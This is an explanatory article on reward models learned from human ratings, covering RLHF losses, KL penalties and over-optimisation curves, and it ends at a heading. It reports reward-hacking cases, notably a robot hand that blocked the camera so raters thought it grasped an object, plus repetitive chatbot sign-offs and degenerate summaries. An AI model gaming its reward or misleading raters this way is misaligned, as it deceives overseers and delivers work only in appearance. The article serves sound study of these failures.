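# Critics and reward models learned from human ratings, and what happens when they are optimised against

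## How human ratings become a score that a machine can optimise

A learned critic is a model that takes in a piece of behaviour, such as a paragraph, a picture or a few seconds of robot movement, and outputs a number. It is trained on people's ratings of similar behaviour. Developers use the number to train or steer a second system, the policy, which produces the behaviour. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over outputs or actions, which sets how likely each one is for a given prompt. The best-known use of learned critics is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which came to wide attention through the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Developers also use learned critics for image generators and robots.

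Learned critics are useful where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. However, a person can easily watch two attempts and pick the better one.

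But the critic only approximates its raters, and training makes the policy produce more of whatever the critic scores highly. Researchers therefore call the score a proxy reward. Misspecification is a lasting difference between what the critic rewards and what its designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains proxy reward in a way the designers did not want. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, a pattern that experimenters have plotted as curves. How soon it begins depends on how the ratings were turned into scores, and on how hard and by what method the optimiser raises those scores.

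### Why a model replaces the raters

People could in principle score the policy's outputs themselves, but there are too many. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model at Meta for about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four candidate answers per prompt, which makes roughly five million answers. At half a minute per answer, one rater working 2,000 hours a year would need more than twenty years to score them all, while the training run took one or two days.

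Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots, which took hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to rate in full. Instead, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. They spent three to five seconds on each pair, and each experiment took between thirty minutes and five hours of human time. A model fitted to those comparisons supplied the rewards for everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

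Besides saving labour, a model lets a computer calculate which small change to an output would raise the score, because the model is a mathematical function that the computer can differentiate. No rater can supply that information for every pixel of an image.

For text, developers usually build the critic out of a language model. They replace the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with a single linear layer that outputs one number. The new layer's input is the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The network computes an output at every token, but the standard recipe keeps only the one at the final token, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The usual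 critic therefore gives one score for the whole answer, without showing how each sentence affected it.

### Kinds of rating and the loss for each

Training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the critic's outputs fit the recorded ratings. The form of the loss depends on what the raters supplied.

If raters give each answer a mark from 1 to 5, the natural loss is the squared error, $(r(x,y) - \text{mark})^2$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the critic's score. An output of 3.2 for an answer marked 4 gives a loss of 0.64. Scores trained this way keep the meaning of the scale, but the scale is coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), raters both marked answers and chose between them. When two answers had the same helpfulness mark, the raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5%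 of the time. Squared error on the marks discards these preferences.

When the ratings are thumbs up or down, the critic is a classifier. It outputs a probability $p$ that the answer would get a thumbs up, and the loss is $-\log p$ if it did and $-\log(1-p)$ if it did not (the binary cross-entropy). Han and colleagues trained such a model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team put together a million examples in which hearts made up 10%. Because hearts are about a hundred times more common in this training data than in real use, the model's output overstates the chance of a heart and is useful mainly for ranking. A label of 0 can mean that the user hated the answer, found it fine, or never uses emojis.

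The most common kind of rating is a choice between two outputs. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. But a choice doesn't include a number, so we need some way to relate it to a score.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual connection is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$, and sets the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

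$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so one writes the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and lets the network output $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The best-fitting weights are those that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making the average of $-\log P$ as small as possible. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ the loss is therefore

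$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If two answers have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31, and the next training step widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other outcome. If the rater picks the second answer, the loss is 1.31, and the step narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where these opposing changes balance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who wins in the same way.

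Fitting a model to real people's ratings takes a few adjustments. Christiano and colleagues let raters declare two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, and dropped pairs that a rater could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, since people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never falls below 5%, which limits how much one careless click on an obvious pair can distort the fit.

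To train the critic, rankings are split into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the critic overfitted within a single pass over the data when the team shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, and that keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), asked labellers to choose the best of four outputs. The formula extends directly to this case, with the chance of choosing an output equal to its $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four.

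The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not fix where zero lies. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 also differ by 1 and also predict 73%. Since raters nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. So a score of 3 on one question and 1 on another does not establish that the first answer is better. The size of the gap between answers to the same prompt does mean something (scores of 4.0 and 2.0 predict 88%), but developers choose the zero afterwards. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of 0 and a constant spread.

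Comparing answers to different prompts would fix those constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced better critics than same-prompt ones in its experiments. It also reports that ordinary classifiers can replace the customary Bradley–Terry models and generally did better.

The choice of loss made only a small difference when Wang and colleagues trained critics on the same prompts and answers with each loss. They tested the critics on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Squared error on the helpfulness marks scored 93.0 and plain Bradley–Terry 91.5. A Bradley–Terry loss that weights each pair by how strongly the raters preferred the winner scored 92.7, or 93.7 when training started from the squared-error model. The quality of the ratings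 made a larger difference. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, earlier critics trained on three older public datasets scored 60% or lower, while a similar model trained on the ratings half of this dataset scored above 80%.

### Reward models, cost models and value functions

A reward model is a learned critic whose score developers want to raise, while a cost model is one whose score they want to lower or keep under a limit, such as a score for harmfulness. The two can have the same network and training and differ only in how they are used. Han and colleagues used their safety critic as another reward, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for helpfulness. With such weights, a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset a loss of safety. A limit prevents this trade once the policy reaches it. But a limit needs a score with a meaningful zero, which pairwise comparisons alone do not provide,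 so a cost model also needs some absolute judgement, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

A value function, unlike a reward model, predicts the total reward (or cost) still to come if the policy carries on as it is. The reward model scores only complete answers. For a half-written answer, the value function estimates the average final score over all the ways the policy might finish it. This estimate depends on the policy, and is higher for the same half-sentence if a better policy will complete it. Developers therefore keep retraining the value function on fresh outputs as the policy changes, while the reward model usually stays fixed. In RLHF the training targets come from the reward model's scores, so the value function inherits the reward model's mistakes. The InstructGPT team started the value function as a copy of the reward model.

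The word "critic" causes confusion because it has several meanings. In reinforcement learning it normally means the value function, and the policy is the "actor", hence "actor-critic methods". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses it in that sense and, a few pages later, for a language model that compares answers against a written list of principles. "Learned critic" is broader than the first sense and covers any model trained from human ratings that scores a behaviour or an output.

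### Best-of-n, policy gradients and reward gradients

The simplest way to optimise against a critic is to draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-$n$, uses only the critic's ranking of the outputs, so adding a constant to every score or doubling them all does not change which output is kept. It also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but it takes $n$ times the computation for every answer. To avoid that repeated computation, developers can fine-tune the policy on the winning outputs, as Han and colleagues did with $n = 4$.

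A policy gradient changes the weights directly. The policy produces an answer, the critic scores it, and the update makes every token of that answer a little more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad. Lambert writes the step as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, the gradient is the direction in which the answer becomes more probable, and $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. In practice $\Psi$ is the score minus a baseline. If the critic gives 0.7 to an answer where the policy's usual result is 0.4, the update has a strength of 0.3. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a value function. A newer method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes the average score of several answers to the same prompt and has no need of a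 value function. Either way the critic can be a black box. It has to return numbers for sampled outputs, and the size of those numbers now matters as well as their order.

Reward gradients open the box. The computer differentiates the score with respect to the output itself, which tells it, for each pixel of an image or each coordinate of a planned movement, whether a slight increase would raise the score and by how much. It can then alter the output directly and repeat. Or it can pass the derivative further back, by the chain rule, into the weights of the policy that made the output:

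$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}.$$

This method requires much more of the critic than a policy gradient does. The critic must be differentiable, the developer must have access to its internals, and its gradients must be accurate as well as its scores. Two critics can give the same score to every output in a test set and still have different gradients between those outputs. The output must also vary continuously. Words are discrete, so with text the gradient has to act on the numbers inside the language model. The advantage is that the optimiser gets thousands or millions of numbers per output, where a policy gradient gets one. This lets it raise the score faster, but it exploits the critic's errors just as quickly as it learns from what the critic gets right.

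### The KL penalty and what it leads to

With nothing to hold it back, an optimiser would put all the policy's probability on whatever single output the critic scores highest. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, meaning the policy as it was before optimisation. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

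The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always gives an answer it used to give one time in five has moved by $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats. The measure is not symmetrical. It grows very large when the new policy often produces something that the old one almost never did, but changes little when the new policy stops giving an answer that the old one used to give.

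The objective is then the average score minus the distance at a price $\beta$ per nat:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters because the reward model's scores may be unreliable on outputs unlike its training data. Some developers fix $\beta$ in advance. Others have also adjusted it during training to hold the policy at a chosen distance, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

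This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full and which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in one line. Define a policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective and the reference policy cancels out:

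$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Under $\pi^*$, each output's probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$.

A chatbot might choose among three answers to a question: a good one, a flattering one that doesn't help much, and a poor one. At $\beta = 0.5$, we multiply the good answer's 20% share by $e^{1.6}$, which gives 0.99. The flattering answer comes to 0.61 and the poor one to 0.79. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.39, gives the new shares.

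| | Score | Before | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8 | 20% | 41% | 78% |
| Flattering answer | 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Poor answer | 0.1 | 65% | 33% | 0% |
| Average score | | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Distance moved (nats) | | 0 | 0.21 | 1.13 |

The good and flattering answers both gain probability at the expense of the poor one. An answer gains probability exactly when its score exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 0.44 in the middle case, regardless of what earned it that score. When $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the good answer starts to take probability from the flattering one, whose share drops from 25% to 22%, still well above where it began. Best-of-n gives similar results. With four draws, the good, flattering and poor answers have shares of 59%, 23% and 18%.

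All this assumes that the critic at least has the order right. Suppose it overrates flattery slightly and gives it 0.9. At $\beta = 0.5$ the good answer still leads, by 37% to 34%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the flattering answer takes 67%. The error is the same size in both cases, and only the pressure has changed. (When exactly such errors do harm is now the subject of theorems.)

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, but this does not matter here, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which then cancels. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of its critic, and two projects' penalties cannot be compared by their $\beta$ values alone.

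Real training only approaches this optimum. The policy learns from the answers it samples, so a high-scoring answer it never samples gets no reinforcement. Developers also usually subtract the penalty from the score of each sampled answer instead of computing the full sum, so the algorithm uses a noisy estimate of the distance.

### Where a critic's errors come from

Some errors are already in the ratings. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the OpenAI researchers who judged summaries agreed 73% of the time, on a task they had designed themselves. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on their raw preferences at 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and raised it to 0.878 by discarding outlying votes and the pairs on which raters split. Random noise like this does limited harm because it averages out over many comparisons, but mistakes that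 raters share remain, and the model learns them more precisely from a larger sample of the same raters. For example, users of Meta's chatbot seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the heart model gave low scores to proper refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety critic to counteract the bias.

Other errors come from having too little data. A critic can fit every comparison it was trained on and still be wrong about the next one, because many different scoring rules fit the same few comparisons. More ratings reduce these errors, but slowly. As the training data in the summarisation study grew from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the critic's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points.

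One test from that study separates these two kinds of error. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people and the critic then chose between the original and edited versions. Overall, people preferred the edited summary 84.1% of the time and the larger critic 82.8%. When the edit shortened the summary, the people's figure fell to 76.4% and the critic's to 62.6%. The people's drop may reflect a bias towards length or a fair dislike of lost detail, but the critic's additional drop was not present in the human judgements. Length and quality were probably correlated enough in the training comparisons that the critic came to rely on length more than its raters did.

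A critic's scores may also be unreliable for outputs unlike anything in its training data. Patel gives the extreme case of a critic trained only on pairs of well-written answers, where raters chose based on formatting. Coherence never varied in those pairs, so the critic had no basis for scoring it and may give neatly formatted nonsense a very high score. This does not matter while the policy writes coherently, but optimisation changes what the policy writes and favours whatever scores highly, including such nonsense. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's critic came from policies that existed before reinforcement learning began. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the underlying mismatch: developers fit the critic to predict comparisons and then use it to train a policy, and a critic that predicts comparisons well can still produce a poor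 policy.

Researchers usually check a critic by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held back from training. This catches errors caused by too little data. It misses any bias that all the raters share, because the held-back comparisons contain the same bias. It also misses errors on novel outputs, because the held-back comparisons come from the same source as the training data. New ratings of the policy's latest outputs do reveal errors of this second kind. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback throughout training for this reason, and found that it kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

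Users of Meta's chatbot often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the ratings partly measured how people say goodbye. When Han and colleagues put too much weight on the reward model trained on hearts, the chatbot began to produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

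## The first deep reward models: simulated robots, Atari games and summaries

Researchers trained agents on models of human ratings well before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced a system called TAMER. A person watches a program play a game and presses one key to approve of its latest move or another to disapprove. A linear model learns to predict these key presses from the state of the game and the move. On each turn, the program makes the move with the highest predicted rating.

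Nine people trained programs to play Tetris in this way. By the third game, their programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while the learning algorithms that Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared five or fewer. Some of those algorithms eventually played much better than the human-trained programs, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games of practice.

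TAMER picks the move with the best immediate rating and doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered what the move will lead to. It learns only while someone is watching and pressing keys. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so a move that once earned praise no longer does. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reported a similar drift ten years later, when labellers rated text from 1 to 10 and their ratings shifted as the text changed. Asking raters to choose between outputs avoids much of this problem, because they don't need a fixed standard.

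### Learning from pairs of clips

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined such choices with deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted in its game or simulator, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusted it to raise the total predicted reward. The software sent a person pairs of clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the person picked the clip in which better things happened. The software also trained a reward predictor on the growing collection of choices and used the updated predictor to reward the agent.

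The person judges a whole clip, but the predictor gives a reward for every time step. To connect the two, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each clip and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(A_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(A_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(B_t)}},$$

where $\hat r(A_t)$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ of clip $A$. An Atari clip has 25 steps. If every step of clip A scores 0.04 more than the matching step of clip B, the totals differ by 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning (before the allowance for careless clicks). One comparison cannot show which of the 25 steps mattered, but thousands of overlapping comparisons can.

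There were in fact three predictors, an arrangement known as an ensemble. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward was the average of their outputs after rescaling. The predictors also helped to choose the questions. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each predictor forecast the winner of each pair, and sent people the pairs on which the forecasts differed most. Where predictors trained on slightly different data disagree, the existing labels have presumably not settled the matter, so a new label should be worth more there. In practice this worked less well than one might expect. When the team compared it with choosing pairs at random, it made performance worse on some tasks. (Later researchers used the disagreement within an ensemble as a defence against over-optimisation.)

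Labelling was heaviest at the start. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent that moved at random. The labelling rate then fell during training and had halved after two million time steps. On Atari, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that it fitted the agent's current behaviour.

The team also took care that people's choices were the agent's only source of information about the goal. It painted over the score display in the Atari games and changed the robot simulations so that a fall no longer ended the attempt, since an agent could otherwise learn from the ending that falling was bad.

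### What a few hundred labels could teach

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated-robot tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. This is probably because a learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success, so agents get useful feedback sooner.

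For a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones. People had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this guided training better than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, agents learned something on most of the seven games, and usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or somewhat worse. In the driving game Enduro, the agents trained on human labels beat the standard algorithm, which rarely overtakes a car by chance and so rarely receives any reward. The human raters rewarded progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Christiano and colleagues report substantial improvement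 on Breakout with synthetic labels, but *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the project, lists it with Q*bert as a game where the system failed. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Nobody had written a reward for this, so the researchers compared clips themselves, making about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant one. With 800 comparisons they taught another robot to run on one leg, and with about 1,300 they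 taught an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. The evidence for these new behaviours is weaker than for the standard tasks, because there was no independent score and the people who judged the videos had also given the labels.

The method was already cheap enough that using fewer labels would have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and that the labour for 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added recordings of expert play to the comparisons, so that agents could first imitate a person and then use the learned reward to improve.

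### The endless rally and the hand in front of the camera

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every label at the start and then freezing the predictor. Agents trained this way did poorly, and in Pong some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept up rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

Every label in this experiment was correct, because the labels were synthetic and came from the game's real score, so rater error did not cause the fault. The fault came from a gap in the data. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so its clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of scoring. According to the paper, the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues add that a predictor without new feedback has to estimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, and may overestimate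 it. Optimisation then turned a player that had never sustained a rally into one that only prolonged rallies. Fresh labels, from a person or the real score, would have ranked a clip with a winning shot above one with another exchange.

A simulated robot hand went wrong for a different reason, the raters' limited view. It was supposed to grasp an object, and the raters watched it through a single camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

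The Pong agent needed more labels, but more labels don't help with the hand. Raters keep rewarding the illusion, and all the predictors in an ensemble would agree on it because they all learned from the same mistaken choices. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

### Language models that learned to copy

In 2019 an OpenAI team applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and first trained it on simple matters of style. The model continued passages from books, and labellers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. After the model was trained with about 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using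 20,000 choices brought little or no further gain.

The team also gave an example of training without the KL penalty. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews stood in for people, and the policy's task was to write text that the classifier would rate as positive. The policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Optimisation caused this fault because the classifier, which could tell positive reviews from negative ones, had not been trained on gibberish, and nothing else kept the policy writing in English.

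Summaries were a harder test. The team collected 60,000 four-way choices for Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It gathered them during training, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended, and retrained the critic 19 times. The labellers' votes strongly favoured the resulting summaries.

| Labellers preferred the trained model to | Reddit posts | News articles |
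|---|---|---|
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| A model trained to imitate those summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The imitating model after training on labels too | 80% | 74% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries word for word from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries from the article. It did choose what to copy with some skill. It began 28% of Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but almost never did so when the post opened with "hi" or "hello". The table's last row compares the model with a program that needs no training. Labellers preferred the program to the model, and they also preferred it to summaries written by people, by 97% to 3% on Reddit.

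The copying model's summaries were more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained to imitate human summaries. The imitating model paraphrased more, and often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so a labeller who rewarded an accurate copy was following them.

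Still, accuracy can't explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The team's explanation was that checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true, and that labellers who worked this way came to favour copies. The agreement figures give some support. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two labellers 46%, where chance would give 25%. A table in the paper's appendix puts agreement between researchers and labellers at only 38%, which would mean that the labellers shared a standard that differed from the researchers' own. (The main text gives this last figure as 46%, so the point is uncertain.)

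The raters and their instructions therefore caused the copying. The critic predicted the raters' choices well, and the optimiser raised the critic's score in the intended way. Further optimisation would presumably have led to even more copying. Labelling during training, the remedy for the Pong fault, contributed indirectly by making raters' errors harder to catch. The system needed answers quickly, so the critic might already have learned from a careless labeller's choices by the time the quality checks identified that person.

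### A sign error

While reorganising the code for the 2019 project, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, because the KL penalty would become a bonus for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out and the penalty still worked. The policy was therefore trained to get the lowest possible ratings while still writing fluent English.

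The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, but the policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run that was going wrong, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

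The cause was a programming mistake involving one minus sign. It did so much damage because the rest of the system worked. The critic had learned which text people found worst, and a critic good enough to steer a policy away from such text can also steer the policy towards it.

### Better labels for better summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI set out to fix the labelling. The team switched from collecting labels continuously to sending labellers large batches, and after each batch it retrained the critic on all the labels collected so far. In paid training, labellers learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the worst performers. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post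 would miss.

These measures worked. On one set of two-way comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The final dataset of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labour.

The policies were also larger than before, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller one's summaries to those by the original posters 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time, about five points less than before. Its summaries also copied less from the posts than those of the untrained model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later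 reproduced the work with Pythia, a family of open models, at several sizes.

The larger critic predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. Each row below covers pairs of summaries written by the same policy.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labellers agree | Critic and labeller agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, imitation only | 69% | 71% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, imitation only | 71% | 70% |
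| 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 60% | 62% |

When comparing the optimised policy's summaries, the critic was right only 62% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Much of this drop is probably because the summaries were more similar and so harder to choose between, since agreement between labellers fell just as far. Still, the drop means that guidance from critics becomes less useful as the policy improves.

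Average accuracy also hid some odd preferences. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger critic scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time. But it scored a post's title above the same title printed twice only 58% of the time. The smaller critic tended to favour summaries that asked for advice, even when the sentence didn't belong. When the team added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, this critic scored the version with the question higher in about two thirds of cases. More than 60% of the posts in the dataset came from two relationship forums, where people usually post to ask for advice. The critic had apparently learned a rule that was right for most of its data and applied it where it was wrong. This is a fault of the data, though the larger critic, trained on the same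 comparisons, mostly avoided it.

### How quality rose and then fell

The same project directly measured what happens when a policy optimises too hard against its critic. The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the critic, changing only $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.10, the policy ended up 3.8 nats from the starting model. The distance was 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05, and weaker penalties let it grow to about 250 nats. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

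At small distances, people liked the summaries more as the critic's score rose. Further out, the critic's score kept rising while people's preference levelled off and then fell. Eventually higher scores went with worse summaries, so choosing summaries at random would have been better than choosing them by score.

Over a summary of 48 tokens, the longest the task allowed, a distance of 250 nats comes to about 5 nats per token, so a typical token had become roughly 180 times as likely as under the starting model. For a post about a landlord who wouldn't repair a broken fridge, the over-optimised policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Other summaries followed almost the same template, with "stubbornly", the compromise offer, three question marks, a complaint about negative effects and a closing plea such as "pls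 halp". They still gave the rough gist of each post. The team later measured a bias towards appeals for help in its small critic, and the same bias may explain the pleas.

The raters rejected the summaries that the critic scored highest, so they were not to blame for this. The critic's training data explain much of it. That version was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and the most heavily optimised summaries among them came from a policy 1.8 nats from its starting point and from best-of-63 sampling, which corresponds to 3.2 nats. The data therefore included nothing from policies like those at the far end of the curve. The policy got that far only under strong optimisation, so the over-optimisation on this curve resulted from the critic's limited training data combined with a weak penalty.

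Consistent with this diagnosis, the team then had labellers compare more than 8,000 pairs of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19 nats, and included these comparisons in the training data for the final critics. The smaller model's final policy stopped at 18 nats and the larger model's at 14, so the smaller model stayed within the distance covered by its critic's training data.

The researchers also used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 draws, to optimise summaries for ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned critics. So over-optimisation can happen without neural networks or human ratings, and a learned critic can be optimised further than a simple formula before quality falls.

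The other experiment compared summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning at the same average score from the critic. Labellers found them about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further in nats. Keeping the best of 512 summaries, for example, moves it only 5.2 nats. A distance that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for another.

Each point on the human curve required new comparisons, and the team measured the curve for only one critic. Researchers who later fitted laws to such curves used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

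## Over-optimisation measured with a model standing in for people

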